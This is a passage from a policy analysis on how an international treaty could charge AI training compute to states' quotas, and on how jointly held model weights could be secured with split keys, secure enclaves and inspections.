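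Merging is harder to record. Engineers can combine two models by averaging their weights, and the European Commission would then count the training compute of both. This works for unrelated models, so merging models of 10 and 14 units produces one that carries 24. But engineers usually merge models with a common ancestor, because averaging unrelated weights rarely gives a usable result. Two fine-tuned versions of B's model carry 25 units each. Adding them gives 50 units, although their training took only 26 in total, because the 24 units they share are counted twice.

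The register therefore has to list the runs behind each model, and the treaty body should add up each run once:

K(m) = the sum of c(r) over all the different runs r behind model m,

where c(r) is the compute that run r used.

| Model | Runs behind it | Units carried | Units newly charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| First fine-tuned version | 1, 2 | 25 | 1 |
| Second fine-tuned version | 1, 3 | 25 | 1 |
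| Merged model | 1, 2, 3 | 26 | 0 |

The new charges add up to 26, as they should. Averaging 400 billion pairs of weights takes about 10^12 operations, which is negligible on this scale. It also arguably falls outside the draft treaty's definition of a training run, because a plain average does not optimise anything. If states had to register only training runs, the merged model would not be covered, so the duty to register should apply to all new weights, however they were made.

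### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The example exempts inference from the cap, but training now includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and is then trained on them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* therefore counts 8 operations per weight for each token of an answer, compared with 6 for ordinary training text. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, also counts the compute used to score the answers, which can require another model.

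Leaving out reinforcement learning would distort the figures considerably. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates what share of a fixed amount of compute should go to reinforcement learning for the best results. That share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. If 28% also held for B's run, reinforcement learning would account for 6.7 of the 24 units, though B's model is almost 600 times larger than any in that comparison.

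Synthetic data, which a model generates for later training, raises the same problem because developers can produce it in a separate job that looks like ordinary inference. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data unless the data is publicly accessible. It also counts rejected samples, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. If the generating model is as large as the new one, generating the 100 samples takes 200 operations per weight for each token of sample length, and training on the 10 takes 60. An exemption for inference would therefore leave out more than three-quarters of the compute.

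A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks the Commission to drop this requirement. It argues that compute spent on synthetic data is not directly connected to the data in the final training mix, and that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up there. This is a fair objection to assigning all the compute to one model, but the facility can still meter the job. The ledger can list the run that generated a dataset under every model that uses it, and leave the compute for unused datasets on the facility account, along with the failed experiments.

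Answers written for ordinary users are harder to charge for, because nobody may know at the time that an engineer will later train on them. The treaty body could estimate the compute used to generate them and charge for it when they enter a training set. It should not charge again for training the model that wrote them, because that model already has its own entry. However, learning from another model's answers (distillation) also affects how much remote users can take from a shared model.

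### Runs split across several sites

Developers can spread one run over several data centres. In 2024, Hyperdimensional's essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that a developer could divide a run into as few as three or four parts, each below the level at which a data centre must check its customers. The technique was still uncertain then. By April 2026, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The largest of these had a fortieth as many weights as B's model.

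Splitting a run does not help a state evade a yearly total if every site reports its share under the same run number, because the treaty body adds the shares. Splitting can, however, affect which state is charged under the custody rule. Suppose B's final run uses 16 units at the facility and 8 in B's own data centre. A location rule would charge 16 to Host and 8 to B. The custody rule charges all 24 to whoever controls the weights, and B may control them from the first day. Developers can divide the training data, the model or both between sites. If they divide only the data, each site needs a complete copy of the weights, so B has one at home and is charged 24 units against a quota of 14. B could instead keep only part of the model at home, which would mean heavier traffic between the sites, or put its data centre under the facility's guards for the length of the run.

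Very small runs can also add up. The draft treaty lets states do runs below 10^22 FLOP without reporting them. One such run uses less than a hundredth of a unit, but a thousand of them could use almost 10 units, more than D's entire quota. The treaty body could cover these runs with a flat yearly charge, based on how many chips each state has outside the sites that report their runs.

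## Legal and accounting tests of control

Under the custody rule, the treaty body moves a charge when control of the weights changes, so its officials must be able to tell when it does. This is easy if a government has an ordinary copy on its own computers, since nobody can stop it from using the model. It is harder if several parties each have some power over the same copy. For example, a company in B might own a model, keep it on rented computers in C and need the B government's permission to sell it. Existing laws and accounting rules deal with similar cases, although nobody wrote them for training quotas.

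### Five meanings of control

Someone who "controls" a model may have any of five powers over it:

- **Ownership:** holding the legal rights in the model, such as the right to sell or license it.
- **Possession:** having the file that contains the weights.
- **Use:** being able to run the model.
- **Copying and alteration:** being able to make more copies of the weights or to change them.
- **Exclusion:** being able to stop other people from doing any of this.

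A party can have one of these powers without the others. A company that stores an encrypted backup for a customer possesses the weights but cannot use them. A subscriber to an online service uses a model without possessing it. A government that bans the export of a model can keep foreigners from using it without owning it or having a copy.

Anyone who can copy the weights gains most of the other powers too, because the original holder will struggle to stop someone who has taken a readable copy elsewhere. The power to alter a model is weaker without the power to copy it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which passes requests to computers the developer runs, so the customer never receives the weights. In a footnote to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the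 model in such a case, but it does not define control.

### New York's buyer clause

The nearest thing in AI law to a charge that moves with a model was a clause in New York's RAISE Act, which legislators passed on 12 June 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The New York State Senate's bill, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed safety duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such training. A frontier model was generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, the buyer became the large developer.

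This is an ownership test, and it would work badly in a quota system. Suppose Host bought every right in B's model except the right to resell it. Host could run, copy and fine-tune the model, yet the charge would stay with B. B could also cheat by selling all its rights to a state with unused quota and secretly keeping a working copy, because the clause made the transfer depend on legal rights and did not mention deleting files.

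The final version of the act dropped the clause. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the whole earlier article. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who trained a frontier model or initiated its training, so someone who merely buys a finished model no longer becomes its developer. California's SB 53 also defines the term this way, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

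Under New York's amended act, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The state therefore has a record of changes in ownership, but responsibility stays with whoever trained the model, much as under the operator rule. No developer ever had to follow the buyer clause, so the amendment does not show that the clause was unworkable. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as a way to bring the act closer to California's law.

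Neither version would have settled a dispute between states, because both define a "person" by a list of private bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The amended act also exempts the Empire AI Consortium, a group of New York research institutions that share a computing centre, so New York does not have to decide who the developer is when the consortium's members train a model together.

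### The provider of a consortium's model

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If several organisations build a model for a consortium, the European Commission would usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider, though it might sometimes treat the consortium itself as the provider. If a company commissions a model from a contractor, the company is the provider, not the contractor. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider.

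Under these rules, neither doing the engineering nor storing the file makes anyone responsible for a model. If the four states in the example had B's engineers train a model for all of them, the provider would probably be the body that runs the facility. This supports charging a new model to the facility account at first.

The EU rules are less helpful once the model is in use. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when a customer can first reach it through an API or when the developer first copies it onto a customer's own computers, and the developer is the provider in both cases. That makes sense for documentation and safety duties, but a quota system has to distinguish a state that sends questions to a model from one that has the weights.

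A developer can also shift the role of provider by contract. If it clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes the provider. A treaty body should not accept such a clause as grounds for moving a charge, because the clause can take effect without any transfer of weights. The European Commission also acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

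### Weights and chips in American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 treated ownership and possession of model weights as separate facts. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report who owned the weights, who possessed them, and how the weights were protected. Under a separate requirement, anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. The order also called for regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

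With all three reports, an official would have known who held a model, where the chips were and which foreign customer had ordered the training. The order did not need to rank these facts, because an official can record both an owner and a possessor. A treaty body that charges quotas has to choose between them when they are in different states. The order is now only a precedent, since a later executive order, reproduced in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, refers to it as revoked.

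In January 2025 the Commerce Department went beyond reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips and created a separate control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers have not published them. The bureau treated the two differently because American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it wanted them to do so only under strict security.

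*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the control applied to weights from training that took 10^26 operations or more, including later training. Officials would normally approve exports to close allies and refuse others. The framework did not require a licence for "deemed exports", which occur when a foreigner gains access to controlled technology inside the exporting country. A compute treaty could adopt the same principle, so that B would not count as controlling a model merely because B's engineers worked on its weights at the facility.

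Under the framework, the United States also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips under American export control, unless the developers published them, as the think tank CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out. This authority is a power of exclusion based on the supply of chips. If a treaty counted it as control, the United States could owe charges for much of the world's training, including the training of models it could not run.

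The framework's legal status is unclear, although people often describe it as rescinded. It took effect on 13 January 2025, according to the congressional auditor GAO. In May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the framework, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that a senior official told staff not to enforce it. The bureau later drafted a final rule, apparently to repeal parts of the framework. It withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The framework was apparently still in the regulations at that point, though officials were not enforcing it.

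### The home state of a company

Quotas belong to states, but companies hold most of the world's advanced models. The treaty therefore needs a rule for assigning each company to a state. This could be the state where the company is registered, where it has its headquarters, where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or where it keeps the weights.

The Diffusion Framework combined several of these tests. One of its main exemptions required a buyer, its headquarters and the headquarters of any ultimate parent all to be in the United States or listed allied countries, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. Location mattered less for weights, because companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo,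 as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

The framework dealt with a situation much like B's use of the shared facility. In the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the bureau warned cloud companies about helping to train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, was outside the listed countries. Because weights are digital, the bureau saw a substantial risk that the customer would send them somewhere that required a licence. In effect, it assumed that the customer would transfer the finished model to its home country.

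Export officials can apply several tests at once because they only have to decide whether to allow a shipment, and they can refuse if a company fails any test. A treaty body that applied several tests at once would charge some models twice. Suppose a company has its headquarters in state B and its parent company in state D, and holds a model that took 6 units to train. Charging both states would record 12 units of training instead of 6.

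Headquarters is probably the best single test, because a government can usually give orders to managers and engineers on its own territory, whereas the parent company may be little more than an office in a low-tax state. But companies can move their headquarters. If this one moved from B to Host, B would get 6 units back and Host would lose 6, even if the weights stayed where they were. The treaty should therefore treat the move as a transfer of the model and require Host to accept the charge beforehand.

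Some states would try to profit from this. A state with unused quota could invite foreign companies to open a nominal headquarters there, as some countries register ships that rarely visit their ports. The global total would still be correct, but the state charged for the training run would have little power over the model. Requiring developers to disclose their owners, as New York does, would help the treaty body spot such arrangements. New York's amended RAISE Act requires large private developers to name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, but publicly traded ones need to name only owners of at least 50%. A government with a 40% stake in a listed developer would therefore not appear in the disclosure, though it might well control what the company does with its weights.

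### Equity and control in greenhouse-gas accounts

Companies that share a factory also have to decide who reports its emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions, offers two approaches. Under the equity share approach, each company reports a share of the emissions equal to its economic interest in the factory. Under the control approach, a company reports all the emissions from operations it controls and none from operations it doesn't. The company can define control as either financial or operational. It has financial control if it can direct the operation's policies so as to gain economic benefits from it, and operational control if it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies.

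Suppose the four states own the facility in proportion to what each gave up for its 30-unit reserve, which makes the shares 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The equity approach would divide the charge for the 24-unit model as follows:

Host 12 + B 4.8 + C 4.8 + D 2.4 = 24 units.

This division is flawed because the charges would stay the same if Host later took the only copy of the model, unless the members also changed their shares in the facility. Equity shares reflect who paid for the model, and a state that paid for 10% may end up with all of it or none.

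The control approach would put all 24 units on one account, which is closer to the custody rule. For emissions, though, operational control depends on who runs the factory. Applied to training, that test would charge whoever ran the facility or the job, as the operator rule does. To get a result closer to the custody rule, a treaty would have to base the test on control of the finished model.

The Protocol also shows what happens if each party chooses its own test. If Host reported all 24 units because it controlled the model, and the other three reported their equity shares, which come to 12, the total would be 36 units, 50% more than the run used. If Host reported only its equity share and the others reported nothing because they lacked control, 12 units would be missing. The Protocol warns companies about double counting but tolerates it in voluntary reports. A compute treaty could not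 tolerate it, because F + S would no longer equal T.

### Plutonium that belongs to someone else

Governments have dealt with foreign property in shared plants before. Britain and France separated plutonium from other countries' used nuclear fuel, and some of that plutonium stayed in their stores for decades. In the late 1990s, nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, agreed on guidelines for managing civil plutonium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published as INFCIRC/549. Each state committed to publishing its holdings every year.

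The main figures cover the separated plutonium inside a country, whoever owns it. Separate lines give the amount that belongs to foreign bodies and the amount that the country holds abroad. In the early 2020s, Britain declared roughly 140 tonnes, of which about 24 tonnes belonged to foreign bodies, most of them Japanese. In 2013 the British government agreed to take ownership of some German and Dutch plutonium that was already in Britain and stayed there.

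A compute treaty could copy this layout. If a company in B stored a 6-unit model in C, the register could list the model among the weights in C and note that it belonged to a company in B. Inspectors could then find the file, and the treaty body would know whom to ask about it.

This would not settle whose allowance the training run is charged to. Britain did not lose any allowance by declaring Japanese plutonium, so it had little reason to argue about which column the material belonged in. C would have a strong reason to argue if the entry used up 6 of its 14 units. Plutonium also takes skill and heavy equipment to use, whereas C could run a readable copy of the weights as soon as it had enough chips.

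### Control in NATO nuclear sharing

States have argued for decades about what it means to control a weapon on another state's territory. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several allied countries, including Belgium, Germany and Italy. American personnel guard the bombs, and nobody can arm them without American codes, but in a war, pilots from the host country might drop them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but it does not define control.

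During the treaty negotiations, the United States argued that these arrangements involved no transfer unless NATO decided to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. Many non-aligned states reject this argument, objecting that the allies train in peacetime to use weapons they have promised never to receive. Russia made similar complaints before announcing in 2023 that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus on what it called the same basis.

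The dispute is partly about when control begins. The American view is that a state controls a weapon only when it can use it, and that the codes keep control in American hands until then. Critics argue that a standing plan to hand over the weapon is already a form of control. A sealed copy of a model would raise the same problem if the facility could switch it off but had promised to leave it on in an emergency, because the state holding the copy would then have the model when it mattered most.

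Host's position is similar, since it could seize the weights at the shared facility. If the treaty counted what Host could do by force, Host would count as controlling every model there and would be charged for every run, as under the location rule. The treaty therefore has to disregard powers that a state could use only by breaking the treaty, and charge the state if it uses them. A promised release in an emergency is different because the treaty would permit it, so the members should decide beforehand which state is charged when it happens.

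### The five tests in three cases

Take a model that used 6 units to train, so that any of the example's accounts could cover it. Each of the following cases starts with the model on the facility account:

- A company with its headquarters in B buys all rights in the model and stores the only copy in a data centre in C. The copy is encrypted, and only staff in B have the keys.
- D has a copy inside a sealed machine. It can run the model but cannot read, copy or alter the weights, and the facility, which still has the original, can switch the machine off.
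- C has a veto over every use of the model but has no copy of the weights and cannot run it. They stay at the facility.

| Test of control | Company in B, weights stored in C | Sealed copy in D | Veto held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | B | Facility account | Facility account |
| Possession | C | D and the facility account | Facility account |
| Use | B | D and the facility account | Facility account |
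| Copying and alteration | B | Facility account | Facility account |
| Exclusion | B and C | Facility account | C |

The exclusion test gives the strangest results. It charges C for a model that C cannot run, and if all four states had a veto, it would charge all four. In MacAskill's proposed project, the United States would have enough votes to block a release of the weights but not to order one, so this test would charge it for every model. A veto may be very valuable to a state that fears its neighbours, but it does not let that state do anything with the model. If the parties divide up quotas to share out AI capability, they have no reason to charge a state for holding a veto.

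Possession is the easiest test to verify, but it charges C for a file that C cannot read. Data centres would have to turn away foreign customers or get their own governments to cover the charge. The use test treats D fairly in normal circumstances, since D benefits from the model, but it would also charge every state that uses a model remotely. Members could no longer share a model at the facility without using up their own quotas.

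### The test that suits a quota

The copying test produces sensible results in all three cases, but it has a gap. Suppose the facility gave up its power to switch off D's machine. D still could not copy the weights, but it could run the model for as long as the machine lasted, even if the other members objected. D would then have much of what a quota is supposed to ration without being charged for the training run.

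A better test is whether a state can run, copy or alter the model without another party's consent. The treaty should count what a company can do as a power of its home state. B is then charged 6 units for its company's model and has 8 left. C is charged nothing for its veto. D is charged nothing while the facility can switch the machine off, but would be charged if it gained permanent use of the machine.

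Under this test, inspectors need to know who has the keys, who can open the sealed machine and whether the switch works. They cannot learn this from a contract or a list of data centres, so members would have to let them examine equipment and procedures that governments and companies prefer to keep secret. The ownership test would require only paperwork, so companies could easily get around it.

Inspectors will sometimes be unable to tell who controls the weights. The treaty could then presume that whoever has a readable copy controls it, unless that party proves otherwise. Encrypted or sealed copies would stay with the previous account only if the holder had let inspectors check the arrangement beforehand. This would encourage states to use arrangements that outsiders can verify, but some honest states would lose quota because they could not prove their case.

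A mistake about a seal could put a small state years over its quota. If D's machine contained the 24-unit model and D broke the seal, D would be charged up to 24 units against a yearly quota of 7. Even if D had used none of that quota, it would be 17 units short, almost two and a half years' worth. The treaty body could deduct the shortfall from D's later quotas, but D would have the model in the meantime and could leave the treaty before the deductions were complete.

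## Holding weights under joint control and proving who has copies

A model belongs on the facility account only while no single state can run, copy or alter it. Keeping the weights in a shared building does not guarantee this, because one state might control the passwords or the guards. William MacAskill's plan for Forethought addresses the passwords. The project would encrypt the weights, give each of its nine founding members a part, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of them (six) agreed. The United States could not decrypt the weights alone, despite holding a majority of the votes, and any four founders could block decryption. MacAskill proposes this protection, if it is technically feasible, in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has built AGI.

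### Splitting the key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable mathematical method, threshold secret sharing, in 1979. Applying it to the weights would be clumsy, because every share would be as large as the original, which is 800 gigabytes for B's model. The facility would instead encrypt the weights with a single key, which is a large number, and split the key. Anyone could then store the encrypted file, since it is useless without the key.

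Suppose the key is 7 and the four members want any three of them to be able to recover it. A computer at the facility picks two random numbers, here 2 and 3, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x² (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder. Each state gets the result for its own value of x.

| State | x | 7 + 2x + 3x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 1 | 12 | 1 |
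| B | 2 | 23 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 40 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 63 | 8 |

The computer then deletes the key and the two random numbers. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three states can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. They multiply their shares by numbers that depend only on which states take part, and add the results. For Host, B and C the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 7 = 7.

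B, C and D would use 6, −8 and 3, which gives 6 − 56 + 24 = −26. Adding 33, a multiple of 11, again gives 7.

Two states together learn nothing about the key. Host and B know that the curve has the value 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2, but exactly one curve fits those values for each possible key from 0 to 10. If the key were 0, for example, the curve would be 7x + 5x², which also gives each of them a 1. In practice, engineers would use a key of up to 78 digits and a much larger prime than 11, so nobody could try all the possibilities.

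The members also have to choose how many shares are needed.

| Scheme | States needed to open the model | States able to block | Shares the members can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 of 9 (MacAskill) | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Requiring all four shares gives every state a veto, but if one state loses its share, or leaves the group and keeps it, nobody can open the file again. Requiring only three avoids that problem, but it lets three states open the file against the fourth's wishes.

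The institutions for managing the key are less developed than the mathematics. Under a related proposal, a large training run could start only after several governments had signed for it cryptographically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this proposal speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or decided how to manage the keys, who should sign, or what happens when a government does not respond.

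### Weights in use

A split key protects a model in storage, but chips need readable weights to run it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that decryption during use leaves the weights vulnerable, and a shared model that answers questions from four countries would be in use all day. Training exposes the weights too. In the earlier example, B's weights were in the memory of 10,000 chips throughout the 56 days of training, before there was a finished file to encrypt. Anyone with physical access to the chips during training or use may be able to copy the weights without any share of the key. At the shared facility, that could be Host, which controls the police and the power supply.

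Gekker and colleagues recommend confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a secure enclave. This is an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if the data centre's own administrators try. Combined with a split key, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its software and issues a signed report of what it is running. Engineers call this attestation.
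3. Each member's computer checks the report. If the software is the version that the members approved, the computer sends its key share in a form that only that enclave can read.
4. With three shares, the enclave rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. The approved software sends out answers and has no command for exporting weights.

Nvidia's H100 already has a built-in key, signature checks and attestation, but physical access remains a problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to resist physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a company renting chips from a cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but it is a poor fit for three states whose model is in a fourth. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, some of the protection also depends on a separate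 processor. Attackers might even leak data by combining operations that the enclave permits individually.

Another reason for caution is that researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an older enclave for ordinary processors, by observing side effects of its calculations or by inducing faults. The members would also have to trust the manufacturer and any government that could order it to hand over the built-in keys.

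Stronger hardware is possible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a secure processor that supervises an AI chip inside an enclosure and could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that such devices still needed research and development. Gekker and colleagues rank a tamper-proof module for weights among the ten most important projects in AI security, and say there is a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and working systems. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and could profit from their recommendations. Their ranking therefore deserves more caution than their description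 of the technology, which agrees with the other assessments.

### Security levels and the host

RAND's report on protecting model weights (2024) defined five security levels that many people in the field now use. The talk *Security*, published by FAR.AI, sums up the lowest level as defence against amateurs.

| Level | Attackers a system should withstand | Example of a measure | Independent layers of security |
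|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – | – |
| SL2 | Common attacks from outside, but not insiders | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing and hardware limits on output | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, with supervised access for everyone | 8 |

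Developers do not publish their security levels, and outside assessments differ. Belfield wrote in 2025 that no company met SL3. A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which it considers too weak against states. Security may have improved in between, or the two may be judging it differently, but neither puts any company at a level designed to stop a government. The newsletter also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

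RAND thought in mid-2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. At a shared facility, the obvious agencies to ask are Host's, but C and D want to protect the model from them most of all. The members could instead bring in guards and engineers from all four states, but then more people might leak the weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to limit authorised access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. MacAskill himself lists weaker information security among the possible drawbacks of an international project.

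Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard assumes an attack by the equivalent of a thousand experts with up to $1 billion and several years. Systems with direct access to the weights would be in a closed zone inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on the data leaving the zone would prevent theft over the network even if other defences failed. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted disks.

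With a limit of 25 kilobytes a second, copying B's 800-gigabyte model would take a year. The same line could carry about 6,000 tokens of text a second, enough for some 125 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. Four countries would want far more than that, but raising the limit would shorten the time a thief needs to copy the model. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

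Host's soldiers could carry out a rack of chips despite any limit on a cable. The draft standard has people work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and a treaty could require each pair to come from different states. The other members would then probably hear of a raid quickly, though the pairs would not stop it.

### Why copies are harder to account for than plutonium

Nuclear inspectors can use a conservation law. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If it has only 88, the inspectors look for the missing 2 kilograms or a measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency backs up these accounts with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

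If an engineer copies B's weights onto a disk, the original keeps the same size and hash, so the register still matches what inspectors find in the store. The treaty's balance, F + S = T, also stays the same. Harack and colleagues describe the burden of proof for negative claims as asymmetric. One hidden disk would refute Host's claim that it has no copy, but no search could prove the claim true.

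Inspectors also can't rely on finding the chips that run a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them can hold all of B's weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would require monitoring only for clusters of sixteen or more. A thief could therefore run the model for a limited number of users on a machine too small for inspectors to know about.

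Stolen plutonium stays dangerous for centuries, but a stolen model becomes outdated, which makes the inspectors' job easier. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, as the research mentioned earlier found, then after three years a developer could match the 24-unit model with 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 units. By then, a copy that inspectors missed would save a cheat very little quota. For charging, members therefore need to be confident about who has copies for only a few years, but a model that could help someone build a weapon would need much longer protection.

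### Confining weights to a few sites

Scher and Thiergart asked how governments could know about every running copy of a model. They think the most promising answer is to keep the weights at a small number of monitored sites, perhaps only the data centre that trained them. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years from November 2024. They call the task straightforward if security is very good and somebody checks it continuously. The security would also have to withstand insiders working for the country that runs the data centre, so they suggest that states collaborate on it. Their upper estimate, late 2029, fits the target in the SL5 draft, but Thiergart worked on both documents, so the agreement is weak evidence.

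Scher and Thiergart find the alternatives less convincing. Developers could encrypt a model so that only certain chips can decrypt it, but those chips may not be secure enough. A more speculative idea is to run one small part of the model at a monitored centre and let members run the rest wherever they like. Nobody could then use the model undetected unless they reproduced the missing part. Governments could also restrict nearly all the world's AI chips, which Scher and Thiergart think would take two to six years.

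If the weights stay at a few sites, inspectors only have to show that nothing large enough to be a copy has left those sites since training began, rather than prove that no copy exists anywhere. They can check this by monitoring the sites' doors, cables and disks with cameras, seals and logs, but the record must have no gaps. RAND warns that one additional, less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection, and cites at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

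A state therefore cannot train a model at home and later have the treaty body certify that the facility holds the only copy. Nor can the body certify this after a split run that put complete weights in B's own data centre. Such models should stay on B's account unless B can prove that it deleted its copy, which is hard because B would have to show that no copy remains.

People can breach any security boundary, but they can also help detect a breach. Scher and Thiergart rate staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers as highly feasible within a year, well ahead of any technical method. An engineer who helped Host make a secret copy might later tell C, especially if C offered asylum.

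The know-how that engineers take home is harder to confine than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that, unlike weights, it generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artefact. Some of it can pass to an outsider in a short conversation. A leak of know-how does less damage to a charging system than a leak of weights, because a state with only the methods still has to train the model, and that run is charged to its quota.

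### Three ways to charge a jointly held model

Suppose B's model stays at the facility under a 3-of-4 key. The treaty body could leave the model's 24 units on the facility account, divide them equally among the members (24 ÷ 4 = 6 each), or charge them to Host because it has physical access. The 6 units of experiments stay on the facility account under all three options.

| Units left for the year | Before the run | Facility account charged | Equal shares | Host charged |
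|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility account | 30 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Host | 35 | 35 | 29 | 11 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

No state can run, copy or alter the model with only its own share of the key, so holding one share each is a weak reason to charge the states equally. Equal charges are also hard on small states, since D would lose six-sevenths of its quota and Host only about a sixth. If a fifth state joined, the treaty body would have to reset every member's charge to 4.8 units. The advantage of equal charges is that they restore 24 units to the facility account, so the members could train a second large model there in the same year. They could also do this by voluntarily lending units to the facility, in proportions that D could manage.

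Under the earlier test, which disregards powers that a state could use only by breaking the treaty, the charge belongs on the facility account. The argument for charging Host instead is that physical access may defeat both the split key and the enclave, which would make the other members' key shares a formality. But charging Host for that reason would bring back the location rule, and Host would then face no further charge if it seized the weights.

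That conclusion assumes that the other members would notice a breach. If Host could copy the weights without leaving a trace, they would not know to move the charge to Host. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaty hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's safeguards, rather than tamper-proof. Tamper evidence is weak protection against the theft of weights, because the copy may be in another building by the time anyone finds the broken seal. It is enough for charging, though, since the treaty body only needs to learn that Host has taken the model in order to charge it 24 units.

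The charge should therefore go to the facility account if all four states help guard the chips and can inspect the seals and the records of outgoing data. If Host refuses this arrangement, the earlier presumption against whoever has a readable copy would apply, and Host could avoid the 24-unit charge only by letting in the other members' guards.

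## Weights kept at the facility, with access only

If all four states guard the chips and check the seals, B's model can stay on the facility account, and the members can use it without any of them receiving the weights. The arrangement resembles the commercial services through which most people already use AI models:

1. The facility stores the encrypted weights and decrypts them only inside its own guarded chips.
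2. A ministry, company or citizen in a member state sends a question over the network.
3. The facility runs the model, returns the answer and deducts the tokens from that member's share of the service.
4. If a member wants a specialised version, it sends training material. The facility's staff fine-tune a copy of the model, store the new weights beside the old ones and record the compute.

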